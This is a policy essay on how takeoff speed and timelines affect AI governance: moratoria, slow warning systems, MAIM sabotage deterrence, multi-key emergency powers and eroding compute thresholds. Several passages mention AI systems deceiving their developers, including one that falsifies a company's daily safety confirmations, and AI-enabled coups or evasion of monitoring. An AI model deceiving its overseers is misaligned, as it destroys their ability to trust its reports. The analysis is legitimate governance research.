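Biological weapons are one of their examples of a successful moratorium, but restraint was clearly uneven. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. This history is good evidence that one side may stop while the other continues, though not that the world would have been safer if the United States had continued too.

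An agreement is less likely to do this kind of damage if it starts only when enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. An AI agreement could likewise wait until the states that hold, say, 90% of advanced chips have joined. It could also exempt research on defences, and lapse if inspectors found a large violation. In a fast takeoff, the entry condition would often prevent the agreement from starting. Governments would then avoid the harm of a partial halt but would need other safety measures.

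### Silence from a slow alarm

A quiet warning system is evidence of safety only if it would have given a warning by now. Let *p* be the probability officials give to a dangerous takeoff having begun, and *d* the probability that their system would already have detected it. If there are no false alarms, then after hearing nothing they should lower their estimate to

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

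Suppose *p* is 10% and officials believe *d* is 90%. After a quiet week, they lower their estimate to about 1%. But if warnings take 84 days to arrive, *d* is zero after a week, and their estimate should still be 10%. In a five-year takeoff, the warning arrives with 95% of the takeoff left, and officials can correct their mistake. In a two-month takeoff, the warning arrives after the takeoff is over.

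Inspections have the same weakness if AI models change faster than inspectors can return. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that better software for agents and further training can considerably extend a model's abilities after inspectors have tested it. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws. MIRI thinks that if governments wait to act until AI research is fully automated, they would need to monitor and respond faster than seems practically possible.

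Officials may also be unsure about events they can plainly see. RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times, with participants playing the US president's senior security advisers. They had to recommend a response to a massive cyberattack while the government was still struggling to find out who was behind it. The game's second turn was set about a week later, which would be almost a quarter of a 30-day takeoff.

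A slow alarm does harm only if officials would otherwise have been more careful. A government without any warning system might feel just as safe, since it would hear no alarm either. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that most projections put the time from fully automated AI research to superintelligence at months to years, which they think is plenty of time to respond. If it turned out to be too short, they say, the same inspection arrangements could support earlier limits with wider safety margins. Earlier limits would help, but "months" could mean only three, in which case a channel with an 84-day response would keep only about 7% of its value.

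International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and reported no diversion of nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, some of it at a research centre the agency had been visiting regularly. The rules had directed inspectors to declared material, so they missed the programme because they looked in the wrong places, not because they worked too slowly. The case therefore supports the claim that a clean inspection can falsely reassure governments. It is reasonable to infer that slow inspections would also do this during a takeoff, but nobody has seen this happen.

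Evaluators can reduce the danger by letting each result expire when the company begins using its next model, however soon that is. Governments can also require a company to confirm every day that none of a list of events has occurred, and treat a missing confirmation as an alarm. Officials would then know within a day that something might be wrong. The confirmations could still be false, especially if the company relied on a deceptive AI system to prepare them.

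### Warnings that provoke a rival

An accurate and timely warning can also do harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let the rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope that no state will bid for dominance if every state expects sabotage. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

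An incident channel or inspection could start such an attack by revealing how far one side is behind. The state that is behind would have to believe that the gap will become permanent, have some means of attack, and accept the risk of retaliation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States is ahead:

- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
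- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would act and delay American AI development by at least six months.
- If it did, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that sabotage and the threat of it hold back American development. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he treats them as largely independent.

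Delaney also explains why a faster takeoff does not always increase the danger. If takeoff is very fast, the rival may notice nothing until it is too late. If it is very slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A takeoff of months to years would give the rival time to notice, and might be fast enough to make it fear being dominated. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps places much of the danger even earlier, in the long and ambiguous period before AI reaches human level. Slower progress would lengthen that period, so it would not necessarily make provocation less likely.

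#### A rival six months ahead

This example uses invented numbers. State A's takeoff begins today, and State B learns from an inspection report that it is six months behind. During takeoff, a state makes steady progress that would take ten years in total at the present pace. B's takeoff will be the same but will start in six months.

| B's choice | If takeoff lasts five years | If takeoff lasts three months |
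|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | A leads by one year's worth of progress | A leads by just over ten years' worth |
| Work faster | B draws level by the end if it works 11% faster throughout its own takeoff | B can't draw level, because A finishes before B starts |
| Steal A's models | B can keep trying for years | B has to succeed within weeks and have enough chips to use them |
| Negotiate a limit with proper checks | An emergency verification system that takes three years leaves two years to use it | Only crude checks are possible |
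| Delay A by six months through sabotage | B removes a modest gap | B removes an enormous gap |

If progress speeds up, a lead that stays at six months can therefore become a large gap in capability. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* made this point in reply to Wildeford and Delaney, who had cited the small time gap with China to question whether anyone would pull far ahead.

Whether B should attack also depends on the risks. Suppose that sabotage works half the time, that it leads to war 10% of the time whether or not it works, and that B counts war and domination by A as losses of 100 units each. Sabotage then halves the chance of domination but adds a 10% risk of war, so it reduces B's expected loss only if the chance of domination is above 20%. If B puts that chance at 5% in the five-year takeoff, it should leave A alone. If B puts it at 60% in the three-month takeoff,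 attacking reduces its expected loss from 60 units to 40.

The report makes more difference in the three-month takeoff. Without it, B might learn nothing about the gap until A had finished, so the report could be the reason B attacks. In a five-year takeoff, B's spies and A's published models would eventually reveal the gap anyway.

Secrecy would still be a poor general rule. If B had wrongly believed A was two years ahead, the same inspection report might calm B and prevent an attack. If A's project were out of A's control, B's interference could also be one of the last ways to stop it.

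#### Would sabotage work, and would states try it?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the MAIM stand-off would be stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and no single step obviously justifies a strike. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out, and its data centres can be rebuilt or replaced by hidden ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states can't easily see how far a rival has got, and a sudden jump could catch them off guard.

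MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, because a developer can resume a damaged training run from an earlier saved version of the model. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret and kept developing AI, only more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* warns that greater security could be dangerously destabilising, because if AI projects become hard to sabotage by covert means or cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Even if a government adds new security measures to protect its AI models from theft, a rival may see the measures as preparation for a bid for dominance.

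Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. Poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early either way. They argue that clearer limits, agreed steps of escalation and inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to their view of the race. In its simplest game-theoretic model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The result depends on the assumed payoffs, but it shows that sabotage could be rational even between states that would both prefer peace.

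States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges, although by MIRI's account it probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. None of these countries yet had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking American or Chinese data centres would be much riskier, and Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars.

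The evidence that bad news alone provokes a rival is weaker. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, said publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. The following spring Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba, and historians commonly list the gap in missiles among his motives. But Khrushchev already knew he was behind, and mainly learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too, so he could no longer bluff.

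#### Making a warning less provocative

A government could begin exchanging information years before takeoff, when the gap is small and neither side has a reason to attack immediately. MIRI suggests placing limits much earlier than automated AI research, on the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can observe these more easily and would have more time to respond to a violation. The limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

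The leader could also combine a warning with an offer, such as pausing its most advanced project while the other side inspects it, which would make the news of a lead less threatening. Delaney raises the possibility of training American AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a model without this rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. China would also need a way to check the training.

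Another approach is to make both a lead and an attack less decisive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on steps that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, and the rival has less to gain from attacking if the state's data centres can survive. This resilience takes years to build, so it has to be in place before a fast takeoff begins.

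A rival's response also depends on what the warning is about. When Root adds shared dangers to his model, such as misaligned AI or its spread to other groups, the two states can cooperate under some conditions. A warning that a system has started to deceive its developers gives a rival a reason to help, whereas news that the system has automated their research may give the rival a reason to attack. The governments could use the incident channel for warnings about misalignment from the start, and leave news about capabilities to a slower exchange in which both sides disclose at the same time.

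### Who controls the safety equipment

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power. The keeper of a chip register would know what every large competitor owns. Some proposals also combine monitoring with enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss chips that disable themselves unless they receive authorisation. This would help against theft and smuggling, but whoever issued the authorisations could also switch off a competitor's AI.

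Takeoff speed matters here because courts, legislatures and newspapers need time to expose and correct an abuse. In a fast takeoff, even a narrow power that expires quickly can have sweeping effects. For example, an official with the power to suspend one training run for 14 days could use it to help a favoured company. In a five-year takeoff, the suspended rival would lose less than 1% of the takeoff and could sue. In a 30-day takeoff, it would lose nearly half, and the favoured company might have a lead its rival could not close before a court heard the case.

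The general worry has historical precedents. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties by an emergency decree that stayed in force until 1945. Governments can also repurpose monitoring equipment. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments therefore have good reason to take apart a foreign inspector's network tap before allowing it into a data centre.

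An AI-enabled coup would be the most extreme abuse, though the reasons to fear one are mainly theoretical. People who attempt a coup normally need help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If obedient AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, refusals would offer much less protection. A leader with emergency control of the best systems might then keep power indefinitely.

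Such a coup needs AI that reliably does what its controller wants, so the danger is greatest if alignment is easy. An emergency power designed to stop an AI that nobody controls might therefore do the most harm if alignment is easy and no such AI appears. This is a serious problem for the claim that institutions with strong legal powers suit any level of alignment difficulty.

But denying governments these powers would not keep power dispersed. In a fast takeoff, the heads of one or two companies might control the most capable systems, and they answer to fewer people than an elected government does. Without the power to stop a company, officials couldn't prevent its managers from using AI to seize power. It is probably better to create the powers but make them hard for any one person to use alone.

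Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large computing clusters, restricting what monitoring devices can do, and using techniques that keep models and data confidential. They are especially cautious about devices that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The number of approvals matters. Suppose that five people hold keys, that each is available in an emergency 90% of the time, and that each has a 10% chance of going along with an abuse, all independently:

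| Approvals required | Chance that enough keyholders are available | Chance that enough would go along with an abuse |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring approval from three of the five keyholders is more dependable and safer than relying on one person, while requiring all five would often leave the government unable to act. The calculation fails if the keyholders are not independent, for instance because one president can dismiss them all. To avoid this, a government could divide the keys among a judge, members of the legislature from different parties, and an allied state. It could even give a key to a rival state, which could not block an urgent shutdown alone as long as any three keys were enough.

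## What happens to the measures if transformative AI is decades away

If takeoff begins in 2050, anyone who held an emergency key in 2027 will probably have retired. Their successors may never have taken part in a drill, and the law that created the keys may describe a kind of AI that nobody builds any more. Governments can fix some of these problems by paying for maintenance, but even a well-maintained measure can become useless when circumstances change. Rules about training runs above a fixed size are the clearest example.

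### A threshold of 10^26 operations

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to AI models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. California's transparency law, SB 53, uses 10^26. Suppose it takes exactly that much computation today to train a model with some dangerous ability. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is

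10^26 / *g*^*t*.

If the compute needed to train the dangerous model falls threefold each year, after five years it would be about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. If it falls sixfold each year, it would be about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.01% of the threshold. In either case, a developer could train the model without the rule ever applying.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that developers could match an earlier result with half the computation after about 8.4 months, though the true figure could plausibly be as short as 4.5 months or as long as 14.3. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The 700-fold saving on GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 is equivalent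 to a similar factor of 2.5 a year.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computation used to train it, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the same capability needs e^(Δ*b*/*k*) times less computation. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, so the factor is about 6. Small errors in *k* matter a lot because it sits in the exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of about 4 and the Llama 3.1 models about 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

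Other estimates differ even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50, and collects estimates from 1.1 to 300. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate between 16 and 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, and includes further training after the initial stage. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a rate of about 1.6 with data and model size held fixed. Some of this disagreement is about what to count, since Epoch AI suspects much of the gain comes from better training data. Companies also often keep their training computation secret, which leaves few models to compare.

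The table converts these rates into numbers of Nvidia H100 chips, assuming a 90-day training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and the conversion assumes that developers achieve 40% of that speed.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Operations needed after five years | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 32,000 |
| 1.6-fold | 9.5 × 10^24 | About 3,100 |
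| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | About 130 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | About 4 |
| 10-fold | 10^21 | 1, for a month |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1, for five minutes |

The last row is implausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. For runs of 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 from better chips. The 2024 estimate implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period. The requirement therefore probably can't keep falling at today's pace for decades, but nobody knows where it would level off. The finding also suggests that a limit on large training runs would slow the erosion a little, because developers would lose the gains that appear only at large scale.

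A threshold can also become too strict. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that society may adapt to a once-dangerous ability, for example through better defences. Efficiency gains therefore set only an upper limit on how fast regulators may need to lower a threshold. Some thresholds are meant to cover the most advanced models instead of a fixed level of danger, and these have to rise. The computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. After five years of such growth, a threshold for the most advanced models would have to be about 3 × 10^29, while one for a fixed ability would have to be 4 × 10^23 at the threefold rate of efficiency gains. A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long.

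The European Union already has this problem. It treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing a "systemic risk", a threshold that dates from 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to spare local firms. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the European Commission had still not committed to changing it.

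### What this does to verification

If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a dangerous training run could be too small within five years for the checks that Baker and colleagues describe, which are meant for work on thousands of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024. They also say that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. Together, the two trends cut the cost of training a given model 3.9-fold a year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $110,000 in five years. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of businesses and universities instead of a few companies.

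In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, suggests that governments could respond by lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for training runs spread over many sites. The first two steps would bring more owners under the rules, and a competent adversary might evade the third. He thinks this kind of control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

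He also thinks governments would need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the field and interview them regularly. But a government might refuse access to its classified research, and interviews would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

If transformative AI is decades away, governments have more years in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett lists fifteen ways this could happen. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a dangerous model, and six difficult to reverse. A model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few, and no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would therefore have to watch small clusters as well.

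### New suppliers and new methods

A chip register depends on today's concentration of chip production in a few factories, which rely on a few suppliers of memory and machines. Barnett notes that new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, so this concentration could well last ten years but might not last thirty. Forethought thinks China is more likely to make its own advanced chips on longer timelines, and in its 2045 scenario China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in AI. By then, a register that relied on today's suppliers might miss much of the world's production. Export controls on chip-making machines could slow the spread of production, though they also give excluded countries a reason to develop their own machines.

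New methods can make a rule obsolete even if all the chips stay where they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes three ways to make a model more capable without much new training: letting it compute for longer before it answers, training it on the output of a stronger model, and fine-tuning it, which typically takes under 1% of the computation used in the original training. A threshold for training computation may miss models improved in any of these ways.

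California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have become outdated within months. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold that seemed sensible in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the bill would probably still not have covered the model.

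Winter and Bullock also use an older example, the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wanted to limit the copying of music on digital recorders, so it made manufacturers pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. People soon copied music on personal computers instead, which the act did not cover. In 1999 a federal court ruled that the act did not apply to an early portable MP3 player either. Congress had regulated the machines it knew about, and a law about training runs could fail in the same way if future AI systems learn continuously while people use them.

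### Agencies, channels and warnings

An agency can keep its staff and budget and still stop doing its job. The US Minerals Management Service, founded in 1982, collected government revenue from offshore oil and regulated drilling safety. In 2008 an official investigation found that employees had accepted gifts from oil companies, and the government broke the agency up after the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010. An AI agency that had to both promote and inspect its country's companies would have a similar conflict of interest, and Barnett expects those companies to grow in wealth and political influence. Forethought warns that over long periods the movement that funds much work on AI risk could also fade, see its values drift or lose its funding.

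Incident channels decay when nobody uses them or when one side stops answering. In April 2023 North Korea stopped picking up the routine daily calls on its lines with South Korea. The American and Russian centres for reducing nuclear risk have lasted better, and their staff always had practice because they exchanged about 25,000 notices under the New START treaty between 2011 and early 2023. When Russia suspended its part in the treaty, it promised to keep reporting missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Routine traffic probably helped preserve the habit of using the channel, though it didn't save the treaty. An AI channel used only for emergencies might be silent for twenty years and then fail when it was needed.

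Warnings also lose credibility when nothing happens, and some of this loss is reasonable. Suppose a group of experts warns that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% a year. An official gives them a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the risk is 1% a year if they are wrong. After five years without a catastrophe, the official should give the experts a 26% chance of being right, and after ten years, 11%. The experts would lose less credibility if they tied the warning to an event, such as AI systems becoming able to do research without human help, because quiet years before that event would not count against them.

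OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People have since cited the episode as a false alarm, though OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment.

An automatic alarm could do the same damage over decades. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting when AI progress speeds up. In simulations it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the cases with no acceleration. A government that ran such a test once a year for twenty years with that error rate would get seven or eight false alarms. The researchers recommend using the method only to decide when to investigate further.

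Lost credibility can lead governments to abandon the measures. In 2006 California bought mobile hospitals and about 2,400 ventilators in case of a flu pandemic. During a budget crisis in 2011, nine years before Covid-19 arrived, the state stopped paying for their upkeep, which saved under $6 million a year. It later gave much of the equipment away.

### Early choices that are hard to undo

Some measures fail because governments can't change them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, an arms-control body, did adapt. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and in 1997, six years after the programme was discovered, its members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them take environmental samples. Each country decides for itself whether to accept the protocol, so no single government could block it, but the countries that most need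 inspecting can stay out. Iran applied it for about two years, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaties that ban chemical weapons and nuclear tests, but it has not completed another since 1996. Any of its 65 members can block a decision, including a decision to change this rule. A treaty founding an AI body with the same rule might be easier to sign, because no government would fear being outvoted, but it could leave members unable to respond to technology developed after they signed.

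Membership terms are just as hard to change. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. An AI treaty that gave special rights to the countries leading in 2027 might suit a takeoff in 2030 but exclude one of the leaders in 2045.

Definitions can also become fixed. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation tends to be harder to change than people expect. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update many details, but its rules for the most advanced AI apply to models rather than the companies that make them, and only legislators can change that. It is often unclear whether a company that modifies a model has created a new one with its own legal duties.

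A moratorium adopted too soon has to last a long time before it is needed. Suppose governments agree on one in 2027, but nobody could have built transformative AI before 2045 anyway. If the agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it will still be in force in 2045 is about 40%. If the yearly chance of collapse is 10%, that falls to about 15%. Voters would meanwhile have put up with a long delay without seeing the danger it was meant to prevent, and might not support a second attempt.

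Nuclear testing is a partial counterexample. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, and the United States soon followed. Yet in August 1963 all three signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Support for a ban survived the failure of the moratorium, although the Cuban missile crisis had given the governments a new reason to agree.

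Barnett thinks governments should act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. But for now he recommends steps short of a moratorium, including tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor how owners use their chips. These steps use up less political support than a moratorium would, and a later moratorium would need them anyway. They would still be a burden on a long timeline, since governments would have to keep up trade controls for decades.

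### What improves with time

A long timeline also gives governments time to build agreements on top of one another. The American and Soviet arms agreements of 1972 relied mainly on satellites and other national means of checking. It took nineteen more years and an enormous political change in the Soviet Union to reach START, the 1991 treaty that allowed intrusive inspections of nuclear sites. But trust can also decline. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019, so a government can't assume that relations will be at their best when transformative AI arrives.

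Long timelines would give research communities time to train people. Forethought expects Chinese attitudes to AI safety to matter more on long timelines, so a safety community in China would also have more effect. Forethought's researchers estimate that effective altruism, the movement behind much of the early work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If the number of engineers who work on verification, now 15, grew as fast, it would reach 200 in about 12 years at 25% and 27 years at 10%. A short crash programme might not find that many qualified people, however much it paid.

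Verification hardware benefits from a long timeline because attackers have more years to find its flaws before anyone depends on it, and because owners have time to replace chips that lack it. If governments required every new chip from 2030 to report its location, and owners replaced their chips every six years, most chips in use by 2036 would have the feature without anyone having to modify millions of older ones. The remaining untracked chips might still be enough for a secret project if the computation it needed had fallen far enough.

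Forethought also expects officials to be more used to AI by then and to have eight to eighteen more years of scientific progress to draw on. But the years before transformative AI may bring a higher risk of engineered pandemics or war between great powers. As economies come to depend on AI, restraint will also become more expensive.

### Keeping measures up to date

One remedy is to let an agency update definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend. They acknowledge that this gives unelected officials power over an important industry. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions also limit how much power Congress can delegate.

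An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but a California Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed this power. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* instead requires the Department of Technology to review the main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only make recommendations, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must adopt any change. This keeps elected politicians in charge, but the reviews could continue for years without changing the law.

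*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends reviewing the threshold at least once a year. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold updated yearly is never more than three times too high, whereas one updated every five years can be 243 times too high. But frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, and each review gives them another chance to lobby.

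Governments could also write a rule that lowers the threshold automatically, for example threefold a year. If the computation needed for a given ability actually falls 1.6-fold a year, then after five years the threshold will be 23 times too low and apply to many harmless models. If it falls sixfold a year, the threshold will be 32 times too high and miss dangerous ones. A better rule would adjust the threshold using measurements of the least computation that produces a certain ability. Individual tests become too easy within months or years, so regulators would need a common scale that links old benchmarks to new ones, like the one Ho and colleagues built.

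International agreements need their own way to update. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country can refuse. An AI treaty could use the faster voting procedure to change thresholds and the slower amendment procedure to cover new types of technology. The voting procedure might deter some governments from joining, because others could later impose stricter limits on them.

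Expiry dates force legislators to decide whether a rule still makes sense, but they can also end a useful measure by accident. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. A similar gap in an AI law could last as long as a fast takeoff. Governments could reduce this danger by putting expiry dates only on powers to restrict or stop AI development, which are the easiest to abuse and the most harmful if they become obsolete. Incident channels, chip registers and reporting duties could stay in force until someone decides to end them.

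## Dividing effort between short and long timelines

The people who could keep a measure working for decades are often the same people who could build an emergency version by 2028. Forecasts from late 2026 allow for advanced AI arriving in 2027 or after 2040, so governments and funders have to divide a small number of experts between the two tasks without knowing when they will need the results.

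### Can work for long timelines wait?

One argument for putting short timelines first is that the work needed if transformative AI arrives in two years has to be done now, while the work needed if it arrives in twenty can be done later. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, makes the related point that preparing for an early arrival has more option value, because people can change their plans if AI arrives late. People who prepare for a late arrival may not have time to change theirs if it arrives early.

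The argument holds for work that can be postponed without loss. But Delaney also points out that some work has to happen in sequence, possibly including some international agreements. Governments have to negotiate a treaty before they can ratify it, and inspectors have to carry out their first inspections before they can learn from them. Spending ten times as much at the end would not fit these steps into a tenth of the time. If a measure takes six consecutive one-year steps and governments will need it in eight years, they have to start within two. If they prepare only for short timelines during the first five years, the measure won't be ready until year eleven.

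Delaney lists several other considerations. Three favour short timelines:

- Fewer people will have had a chance to work on the problem, so each of them matters more.
- It is easier to predict how developers will build the decisive systems, so plans can be more specific.
- Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall should expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines. Delaney calls working on these cases firefighting.

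Three others favour long timelines:

- Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later.
- A later US administration may be more willing to regulate AI than the present one.
- Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely should expect most of the cases in which humanity survives to have long timelines. Delaney calls working on these cases "playing to your outs", a phrase from poker.

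Firefighting and playing to your outs are opposing strategies, and the choice between them depends partly on alignment difficulty. In the following invented example, extra work raises the odds of avoiding catastrophe (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10%.

| Alignment | Chance of success without the extra work | Gain if the extra work goes to short timelines | Gain if it goes to long timelines |
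|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% on short timelines, 97% on long ones | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Hard | 2% on short timelines, 40% on long ones | 0.2 points | 2.3 points |

If alignment is easy, long timelines will probably go well without extra safety work, so that work does more good on short ones. If alignment is hard, the extra work is too little to make a short timeline go well, so it does more good on long ones. A measure can therefore be worth having at every level of alignment difficulty, but its priority still depends on how hard alignment is.

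### Forethought's estimates

In January 2026 Forethought tried to estimate how much good people can do on each timeline, leaving aside how likely each one is. Its three scenarios have full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045:

- In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and the world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI.
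- In the 2035 scenario, the leader is probably still American but may be a new company or a government project. Society has had a decade to get used to AI at today's level or above.
- In the 2045 scenario, AI has long been part of the economy, and takeoff is probably slower than in the other two.

Forethought distinguishes takeover impact, which raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover (*p*), from trajectory impact, which raises the value of the future if humanity avoids one (*V*), for example by preventing a coup. If a future under AI control counts as worth nothing, the expected value of the future is roughly *p* × *V*, so a gain in *p* counts for more when *V* is high, and a gain in *V* counts for more when *p* is high. If *p* is 80% and *V* is 50 on a scale of 100, one more percentage point of *p* adds 0.5 to the expected value, and one more point of *V* adds 0.8.

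People who recommend working on short timelines usually compare only how much they could raise *p*. Forethought's researchers also examined whether *V* differs between short and long timelines. They broke *V* into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. Two of the researchers, called Mia and Will in the note, then guessed the numbers separately. The forum version of the note, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, lists their guesses in a table. Each cell below gives Mia's figure first and Will's second.

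| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people seizing nearly all power is avoided | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered disease, are avoided | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Those people think well and bargain well with others | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
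| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

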